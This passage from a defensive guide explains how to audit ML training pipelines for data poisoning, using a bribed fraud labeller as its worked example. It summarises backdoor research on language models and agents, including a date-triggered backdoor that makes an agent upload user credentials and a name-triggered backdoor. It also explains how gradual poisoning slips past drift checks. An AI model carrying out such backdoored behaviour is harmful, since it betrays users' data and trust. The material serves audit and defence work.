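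Each audit trained 27 models, with between 0.001% and 1% of the data poisoned. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested a model without the added poison, in case it already associated the pattern with the chosen label. They found that any poison someone else had put in the dataset didn't affect the measurement unless its trigger matched theirs.

Next, they looked for training settings that would raise the resistance point. Developers already try many combinations of settings, such as how quickly the model changes its weights and how many examples it processes at once, to find the most accurate. Mithridates adds a second goal, to make the crude backdoor fail. The search poisons the data at twice the original resistance point, trains 360 models and can rank them with a single score:

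score = α × accuracy on the normal task − (1 − α) × success of the backdoor

The constant α sets how much accuracy the engineer will give up to weaken the backdoor. An engineer who would give up three percentage points of accuracy to reduce the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero would set α to 100/103, or about 0.97.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method on four image datasets and one text dataset.

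| Dataset | Model's task | Training items | Resistance point, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Identify clothing | 60,000 | 0.035% → 0.120% | 92.7% → 90.5% |
| CelebA-Smile | Detect smiles | 162,770 | 0.031% → 0.121% | 92.8% → 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Identify animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 0.006% → 0.032% | 89.3% → 86.5% |
| ImageNet | Sort pictures into 1,000 classes | 1,281,167 | 0.004% → 0.010% | 57.9% → 54.6% |
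| RTE | Judge whether one text implies another | 2,490 | 0.402% → 1.566% | 70.2% → 68.9% |

The settings found by the search made the models 2.5 to 5.3 times as resistant, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The models had little resistance to begin with. On CIFAR-10, an attack needed three poisoned images before the search and 16 afterwards, which a determined attacker could still supply.

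The settings also raised the resistance points against four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. For example, an attacker using a single-pixel trigger needed to have 0.588% of the data poisoned instead of 0.194%. When many devices trained a CIFAR-10 model together, an attacker had to control 9% of them instead of 4%.

Larger gains in resistance reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy, by 15 percentage points when it became about nine times as resistant and by 42 when it became about 100 times as resistant. Resistant settings can also harm rare classes, because they discourage the model from learning patterns that few examples support. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures, the resistant settings made the model worse at recognising cats. This matters to the lender because only 400 of its 2 million weekly transactions are gift-card frauds, and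 a classifier that ignored 400 false labels might also ignore 400 correct ones.

Mithridates measures resistance to backdoors, but the bribed labeller's attack has no trigger. The lender could draw a similar curve by changing more and more gift-card labels in its copy of the data, retraining each time, and testing the classifier on gift-card frauds with confirmed labels.

An auditor can combine a resistance measurement with the result of a seeded test:

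poisoned items the attacker must submit ≈ items needed to affect the model ÷ miss rate

If 250 documents are enough and the filters miss 5% of them, the attacker has to submit about 5,000. *AI Integrity* makes a similar calculation for an imagined model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If the filters caught 99.9% of the poison, an attacker could still succeed by supplying 0.00029% of the text.

### Resistance in language models

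Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure a pipeline's resistance as the share of training data an attacker must poison, which could mislead a language model developer. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If the dataset grows tenfold and an attacker still needs 250 poisoned examples, the required share falls to a tenth, although the attack is no easier. An auditor should therefore report the number as well as the share.

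Pallakonda and colleagues produced something close to a Mithridates curve for an AI agent. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor made the agent upload the user's credentials when the system date reached 2026, and they counted it as learned if it worked at least 90% of the time. No model learned it from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data, but models commonly learned it from about 1,000.

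Repeating the training run matters near the threshold. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random seed, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so an auditor who had trained only one of those models could have judged the pipeline either resistant or defenceless.

The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs to take effect may differ between agents, so a developer has to measure its own pipeline. Boisvert and colleagues found that a backdoor began to affect their web agents at 225 poisoned examples, and that fewer were enough to affect their customer service agents.

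Training settings affect how often backdoors work in language models too. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports on models that describe code in words. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, backdoors worked more than 80% of the time when the models trained on one example at a time, but less than 5% of the time when they trained on 32 at once. The larger batches also made the summaries worse, and one model became almost useless.

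### What if the staff know, or the poison is too easy?

The lender's analysts completed the full sample in only eight of 26 weeks, but they would surely complete it in a week when they knew the auditor was counting. She can avoid this by seeding four records a week for 15 weeks and telling only the executive who approved the test and the person who can stop it.

Because the analysts work with live data, the auditor puts the test records only in their review queue and adds a block that removes every record on her list before training. The block's log shows which records the analysts missed. If the analysts skip a week, they will miss all four of that week's records, so she should count weeks instead of records. After fifteen weeks without a miss, the upper limit on the share of weeks in which the check fails would still be 18%.

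A harder objection to answer is that test poison is easier to catch than real poison, because an auditor tends to seed what she already knows about, while an attacker can keep adjusting the poison until it passes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tested attackers who had adapted to one of two methods for finding false labels. Deleting the most suspicious 5% of the data lowered the attack's success by only four to five percentage points, and switching to the other method didn't help. Beyond a certain point, catching more of the poison didn't reduce the attack's success any further, so a high detection rate doesn't guarantee a safe model.

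*AI Integrity* suggests asking specialists to attack the replica in several rounds. In the first round, they know all the defences and have full access, and in each later round they have fewer advantages. If the checks don't stop them until the third round, the developer knows roughly how capable an attacker it can withstand.

The lender could run a much smaller test by paying an experienced labeller from another firm to write 20 false labels that she thinks would pass. If the analysts catch all 20, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 14%, but it applies to poison designed by someone who knows the job. Software can also help. The method in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) searches for the realistic data errors that most damage a pipeline, and a bribed labeller's work would look much like those errors.

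### Testing without a full training run

The auditor can calculate the miss rate without training a model, once she knows which seeded records reached the training files. She needs to train one only to find out what it would learn from those records. The lender already retrains every week, so one more run on the copy adds little work. In the Mithridates experiments, a CIFAR-10 model took eight to ten minutes to train, so an audit of 27 models would take about four hours on one graphics processor. The same audit on ImageNet would take more than three days.

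No developer would train a leading language model 27 times for an audit. *AI Integrity* states that it is unclear how to test poisoning in pretraining at all, because the poison has to survive all the later training. A developer can instead repeat only the fine-tuning, as Pallakonda and colleagues did, or train much smaller models.

An auditor who tests only a small model may underestimate how much a small amount of poisoned data affects a larger model, and overestimate how much of the effect remains after fine-tuning on clean data. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of five sizes to prefer one brand over another. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, the preference rose by 3 percentage points in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 11 points in the largest (1.3 billion). With 0.1% poisoned, it rose by about 19 points in both, but after fine-tuning on clean data the effect was still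 7 points in the smallest and under 3 in the largest.

Another shortcut, training on the poisoned examples without the clean data, can make an auditor miss an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to answer in German. Every request for a list came from a user called Michael. The trained model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael.

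Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists helped the model connect German with the name instead of with the task. When they kept the dataset at 30,000 lists, the backdoor worked best with 30% of them poisoned and not at all with 0% or 100%. The halfway rule in Mithridates would fail here if an auditor measured only 0% and 100%. Unrelated clean data didn't produce the effect, so a scaled-down test should still include clean examples of the same kind as the poison, in several proportions.

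## What should a pipeline security audit examine?

A seeded test measures how well a check catches one kind of poison, so an auditor has to decide which checks to test and which kinds of poison to worry about. The lender's first audit started from a framework's requirements, which didn't help with either decision. A second audit can start by identifying who could alter the data, then follow the data through the pipeline as it runs and test each stage for the changes those people could make.

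### Who could alter the data, and what would they gain?

The auditor begins by listing everyone who can change the training data, what each of them can change, and what they would gain. At the lender, a labeller can change the labels on the transactions she handles, and a criminal who buys gift cards with stolen card numbers would pay her to do it. Anyone on the fraud team can edit the spreadsheet of corrected labels. An engineer can change the script that merges the spreadsheet into the training data, and so can anyone who has stolen the engineer's access token.

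The auditor looks first where an attacker could gain the most. A bribe makes sense only if the classifier then approves purchases worth more than the bribe, so she picks ten kinds of merchant whose goods are easy to resell, such as sellers of gift cards, phones and jewellery.

A standard list of threats can help the auditor avoid gaps. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security into machine learning projects, uses one called STRIDE. It covers spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one shouldn't have). The bribed labeller uses her own account and normal permissions, so her attack fits tampering better than spoofing or elevation of privilege. An auditor who counts only unauthorised changes as tampering would miss her.

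### Mapping the pipeline as it runs

Next, the auditor maps the pipeline from its logs and code. She traces one real training run back to its sources and checks which accounts can write to the data, as she did when measuring how much the lender's practice differed from its documents.

She then looks for places where one person can change data without anyone checking it before training, such as the fraud team's spreadsheet.

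Some developers keep an AI bill of materials, a list of the datasets, models and software that make up a system. The list can save the auditor time if it names the person behind each claim, links to evidence and states what it leaves out. But OWASP warns that it blocks nothing until somebody builds a check that reads it. The auditor can test for such a check by deleting a dataset from the list in a copy of the pipeline and starting a training run. If the run still uses the dataset, the list isn't controlling which data the pipeline trains on.

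### The audit, stage by stage

For each stage of the pipeline, the auditor needs a question, evidence she has obtained herself, a test, and a criterion for failure. She sets the criterion before running the test because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards. She uses a copy of the pipeline for any test that changes something.

| Stage | Question | Evidence to obtain first-hand | Test | Failure |
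|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and suppliers | Could a supplier deliver false or incomplete data unnoticed? | The original delivery and the supplier's log | Send some items twice; compare row counts with an independent record | One person labels both copies, or rows are missing without a reason |
| Labelling | Do anyone's errors cluster where an attacker would profit? | Every label, with the account and time | Relabel a sample of each person's high-risk work without showing the first label | Disagreements exceed a limit set in advance |
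| Storage and write access | Would a change after delivery stop the training run? | Permissions and logs from the storage system | Change one record, then start a run | The run continues |
| Transformation code | Does a script alter labels or drop rows? | The version of the code that the last run used | Rerun it on the original delivery and compare the results | Nobody can explain a difference |
| Fine-tuning and feedback data | How much can one contributor add? | The number of items from each account | Submit harmless marked items from several test accounts | Nothing limits or reviews them |
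| Evaluation sets | Would the test data expose a targeted attack? | Who labelled it and who can edit it | Score each group separately, using independent labels | The same people labelled the training and test data, or the total score hides a weak group |
| Release approval | Would a bad result stop the release? | The release system's settings and log | Submit a model that fails for one group | The system releases it, or its author can approve it alone |
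| Retraining | Do all the checks run on the new data? | The log of each check for every run | Turn one check off and start a run | Training goes ahead |
| Rollback | Can the team restore a model from before the poisoning? | Stored models, with the data that trained them | Ask for an old model at an unannounced time | The team can't restore it, or can't tell which data trained it |

The storage test follows advice in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend keeping data in a database that accepts additions but no silent edits, and verifying its certificate whenever a training run uses it. If that check fails, they advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database. A pipeline that logs a warning and continues training would fail this test.

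Rerunning the transformation code can expose deleted rows. Suppose the labelling firm delivers 2,000,000 transactions, and 1,999,200 reach the training file. If rerunning the script removes only 790 duplicates, the auditor still has to account for the other ten missing rows. If the script also shuffles the data, she compares the records without regard to their order.

A check also covers more if it happens later in the pipeline. OWASP recommends separating the environment where engineers train the model from the one where they prepare the data. The lender could then relabel a sample just before the data enters the training environment. The script would already have merged the spreadsheet, so the sample would include the fraud team's corrections as well as the firm's labels.

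Automatic rollback to the previous release may not be enough, because the attacker may have poisoned the data for that release too. The auditor should pick a model several months old and time how long the team takes to put it back into use.

### Auditing the lender again

Suppose the auditor applies this method in a week when the labeller has again marked all 400 gift-card frauds as legitimate.

The labelling firm offers a signed statement that it knows of no compromised data, which is true because it doesn't know about the bribe. The statement may help the lender in a lawsuit, but the auditor can't learn anything about the labels from it. She sends 200 transactions through twice, and the same account labels both copies every time. The firm fails the supplier test because nobody gives a second opinion, although this doesn't show that any label is false. The row counts match the lender's payment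 records for every type of merchant, so nobody has deleted any transactions.

The labelling test finds the false labels. Suppose ten labellers each handle one of the ten kinds of merchant on the auditor's list, and each labels about 5,000 purchases a week. The auditor draws 300 purchases from each labeller's work, 3,000 in all, and gives them to the lender's analysts to relabel without seeing the firm's labels or the labellers' names. The relabelling takes 25 hours, the same as the analysts already spend on it in most weeks.

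At the usual 2% rate of honest disagreement, the auditor expects about six disagreements in each sample of 300. She sets the limit at 15, which an honest labeller would reach less than 0.2% of the time. In the gift-card group, 400 of the 5,000 labels (8%) are false, so a sample of 300 contains about 24 false labels and five or six honest disagreements. The total of about 30 is well over the limit. Even if the analysts recognised only half of the false labels, the sample would still reach the limit about three times in four.

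The improvement comes from which transactions the auditor checks. If she had drawn 3,000 at random from all two million, the sample would have contained 0.6 false labels on average, mixed in with about 60 honest disagreements from hundreds of labellers.

If 24 of the 300 labels are false, the auditor can estimate that the labeller mislabelled about 400 that week, with a 95% range of roughly 270 to 580. The analysts can relabel all 5,000 in about 42 hours. The result doesn't prove that anyone paid the labeller, who might have misunderstood an instruction about gift cards. The auditor would look at when the errors began, whether the instructions changed then, and whether the labeller can explain them.

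The evaluation test also fails because the labelling firm labelled the test data. The auditor replaces those labels with customers' fraud reports, using transactions old enough for customers to have noticed a problem. With these labels, the score for gift-card sellers shows that the classifier misses their frauds, but only the relabelling reveals whose labels caused the problem. The release check also fails, because the lender approves models on their total score.

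The access controls and encryption pass again, but the auditor now counts them only as evidence that outsiders probably didn't alter the files.

### What the second audit could still miss

The labelling test would probably miss a more cautious labeller. If she falsified only 20 of the 400 gift-card frauds, the sample would contain about one false label. With a limit of 15, the test has a 95% chance of detecting a labeller only if she falsifies about 270 or more of her 5,000 labels. The auditor can detect smaller numbers of false labels by drawing larger samples, but checking them takes more of the analysts' time.

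The test also depends on the auditor's list of merchants. An attacker might profit through a kind of merchant the auditor hasn't thought of, perhaps pharmacies or charities. The auditor can reduce this risk by adding a few randomly chosen kinds of merchant each week, but she would still miss a labeller whose work she never samples.

Blind relabelling can't detect clean-label poison, such as many real, honest purchases that share an unusual feature the classifier learns to trust. Relabelling would also fail if the attacker had bribed the analysts, which is one reason to compare some of the analysts' labels with customers' reports.

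Slow poisoning is harder to catch with checks that look for sudden changes. The NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes in a system's performance probably come from data drift, the natural change in data over time, while abrupt, dramatic changes are more likely to come from an attack. An attacker who knows this rule can avoid it, though it may hold for most attacks. If the labeller falsifies 20 gift-card labels in the first week, 40 in the second and so on, she will be falsifying all 400 by the 20th week, and no week will look very different from the one before.

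Comparing each new model with the previous one has the same weakness. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends this comparison, along with a search for drops in specific areas. The lender should also compare each new model with a fixed model from the previous year, on the same gift-card frauds. Blind relabelling doesn't depend on earlier weeks, so it would probably expose the slow attack by week 14, when 280 of the labels are false.

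### Does the published guidance ask for results or documents?

No single audit procedure has become standard. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. Better protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations. Auditors can use existing guidance in the meantime, but they have to notice where it would accept a document instead of a test result.

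The NSA and its American and allied partners advise companies to ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. A signed statement is enough to meet this recommendation, and a supplier that is unaware of poisoning in its data could honestly sign one. The agencies also say that dataset curators and model developers should ideally provide evidence, such as test results, that their filtering methods work. They don't prescribe a filtering method, because they consider the research too unsettled. They also call for verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model.

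OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has 32 tests. Version 1.0, released in November 2025, covers four layers (application, model, data and infrastructure), according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The test for poisoned training sets is in the model layer, and the tests for fine-tuning poisoning and supply chain tampering are in the infrastructure layer. None of the five data-layer tests has poisoning in its title, so a company that ordered only those tests might wrongly assume that they covered it.

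Zhang and colleagues focus on who does the work, defining eight roles that range from business stakeholder to an engineer who handles security assessments and testing. They illustrate the framework with a pedestrian detection system. They present it as a general method for organisations to adapt, so a company could fill all eight roles and write a threat analysis without setting a limit on how many false labels may get through.

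*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) scores 62 controls from 0 to 3 on the evidence an assessor can inspect. A company gets 0 for not screening its training data for poison, 1 for occasional checks, 2 for automated checks, and 3 for continuous checks that can block the data. For labels, checking a sample gets 2 and systematic checks get 3. Rollback must be automated and tested to get 3, but a company can get 2 for documenting an audit of its fine-tuning data.

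| Guidance | A document is enough for | A result is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners | A supplier's certificate | Evidence that filters work, ideally; checks on new data |
| OWASP testing guide | Nothing, if an auditor uses it as intended | Every test |
| Zhang and colleagues | Roles and threat analysis | Tests that the organisation chooses |
| Huang and colleagues | Middle scores on some controls | Top scores on many controls |

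The scores don't measure how much poison gets through. The lender would get a 2 for checking labels whether its analysts relabelled 15,000 transactions or 3,000. A developer could get a 3 for screening by running a word filter on every dataset and blocking whatever it flagged, even though such filters caught almost none of the poison made by Draganov and colleagues. An auditor should report the miss rate from a seeded test alongside the scores.

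The way the framework combines scores is more useful. It divides the controls behind each defence into mandatory ones, which nothing can replace, and compensating ones, any of which will do:

strength of a defence = the smaller of (lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score)

Suppose an assessor treats label checks (scored 1) and access control (scored 3) as mandatory for the lender, and poison screening (scored 2) and provenance records (scored 3) as compensating controls. The strength is the smaller of 1 and 3, which is 1. Averaging the four scores would have given 2.25, and the good access control would have hidden the weak label checks. The result depends on which controls the assessor calls mandatory, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is a policy choice.

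A computer proof shows that the framework's scoring rules are consistent. For example, a stronger control never makes an attack look easier. The proof doesn't show that a high score makes poisoning harder in practice. A trial on five open-source projects scored only 15 of the 62 controls, and none of those dealt with labels or poison screening. The evidence for several controls could be a project's README, a file in which developers describe their own software.

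Two assessors also scored two of the projects separately. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and differed by one point in 11. In the remaining case, one gave vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other a 2. They disagreed mostly where a document described a practice but no separate file or setting showed that anyone enforced it. In such cases the framework uses the lower score, and it gives 0 for any control without evidence. An auditor of the lender could sensibly do the same, so that a missing log counts against the lender.

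Older guidance already distinguished several ways a control can fail. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) cites a checklist for assessing whether a control is present, whether it works without errors, whether it serves the security policy's goals, and whether people follow it in practice. But one of the paper's own sample questions is whether authorised people labelled the data. The lender could truthfully answer yes, because the bribed labeller was authorised.

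### Independence and access

An auditor can run all these tests and still reach the wrong conclusion if the company chooses what she sees. The manager who asked for the missing relabelling tickets should not pick the weeks she examines, and the labelling firm should not know which transactions she will sample. She needs to query the label log herself, copy the training code, and talk to analysts without their manager present.

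*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They would also choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. Most of this would suit a lender too, although a small one may struggle to find an auditor who understands both fraud and machine learning.

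An internal team can do much of the testing and will probably know the pipeline better than an outside team would, but its members may be judging their own work. In the framework by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, the same engineer manages day-to-day security and carries out the security assessments. A company with only one such engineer could have someone from another department draw the samples and record the results.

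Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The lender's auditor therefore has to assume that the lender hasn't prepared a false database for her, and she should state this assumption in her report. She can test part of it by comparing the labels with the card network's dispute records, which the lender can't edit.

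### How often to repeat the audit

The lender trains 52 models a year, so an annual audit that tested one week's data would leave the other 51 models unexamined. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining occasional deep reviews with reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Every weekly run should include the relabelling and the scores for each kind of merchant. The auditor could repeat all the tests, including the interviews and the rollback exercise, once a year.

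OWASP suggests using more than one threshold to screen for unusual training data, so that moderately odd items raise an alert and very odd ones are filtered out. The lender could do something similar each week. The analysts could relabel another 300 items if they find ten disagreements in a group of 300, and stop the training run until someone has investigated if they find 15.

Some events should trigger a new audit of the affected stages without waiting for the annual one:

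- the lender changes its labelling firm or adds another source of labels;
- someone steals or exposes a credential that can write to the training data;
- engineers change the transformation code or the rules for approving a release;
- losses rise for one kind of merchant without an obvious reason.

The auditor doesn't have to repeat every test each time. If the lender hires a new labelling firm, the old result on labels no longer applies, but the storage test doesn't need repeating. If someone steals a credential, the lender should compare the stored data with a copy from before the theft, which it can do only if it kept one.

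### What can a small organisation check?

Suppose a company of three people downloads a language model and fine-tunes it on 2,000 customer-service answers. It can't examine the data the original model was trained on, and it can't afford an outside audit, but it can check its own data more thoroughly than a large developer can. At a minute each, someone could read all 2,000 answers in about 33 hours. This would expose strange phrases, links and instructions, but not poison that looks innocent.

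AWS's advice is practical for a company this size. The company can record who changed the data, what they changed and when, and keep old versions of the data and the model. It can also test the downloaded model and the fine-tuned one on the same questions and look for subjects where the fine-tuned model's answers are worse. AWS sells tools for several of these steps, but a shared folder with version history and a spreadsheet of test results would be enough for a basic version.

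The company can compare the downloaded model file's hash with the publisher's and first open the file on an isolated machine. OWASP warns that public hubs have repeatedly carried model files containing malicious code, and suggests scanning a file for such code and listing the model's layers without loading it. These checks can find a replaced file or hidden code but not a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned data, so the company might also run a trigger scanner such as Microsoft's.

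The company can also choose its supplier carefully. The NSA and its partners advise caution with any model whose developer gives no assurances about its training data. They also recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled datasets avoid using them for now. If a company has 2,000 good answers of its own, adding 50,000 unread ones from the web would make its data much harder to check.

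Because the company can't rule out a backdoor in the original model, it should limit what the finished system can do. An attacker gains less from a backdoor in a customer-service model that can draft refunds but can't send them.

### How to word the findings

A reader of the first audit would have learned that the lender met its data security requirements. The second audit should report what the auditor tested, what she found, and how much poisoned data the test could have missed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings include their assumptions and the conditions under which they hold, and that they expire when those conditions change.

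| Situation | Uninformative wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| The test found false labels | "Minor exception in label quality" | "Relabelling found 24 false labels among 300 gift-card purchases from one account. We estimate 270 to 580 in that week's 5,000. We have not established the cause." |
| The test found nothing | "Compliant with data poisoning requirements" | "We found no poisoning in the other nine groups. The test had a 95% chance of detecting a labeller who falsified 270 or more of 5,000 labels. It would not detect correctly labelled poison." |
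| Nobody ran a test | "Not applicable" | "We did not test for backdoors and can draw no conclusion about them." |
| The evidence was a document | "Supplier control in place" | "The supplier certified that it knew of no compromised data. We did not verify this." |

The finding on the other nine groups should also include the week of the sample and the fact that the analysts relabelled the transactions without seeing the firm's labels. The finding would no longer apply if the labelling firm reassigned the work, because the people the auditor sampled would no longer be doing it. If the lender publishes a summary, it can leave out the account names and the exact limit, since knowing the limit would help another dishonest labeller stay below it. The summary should still list the kinds of poison the auditor didn't test for.
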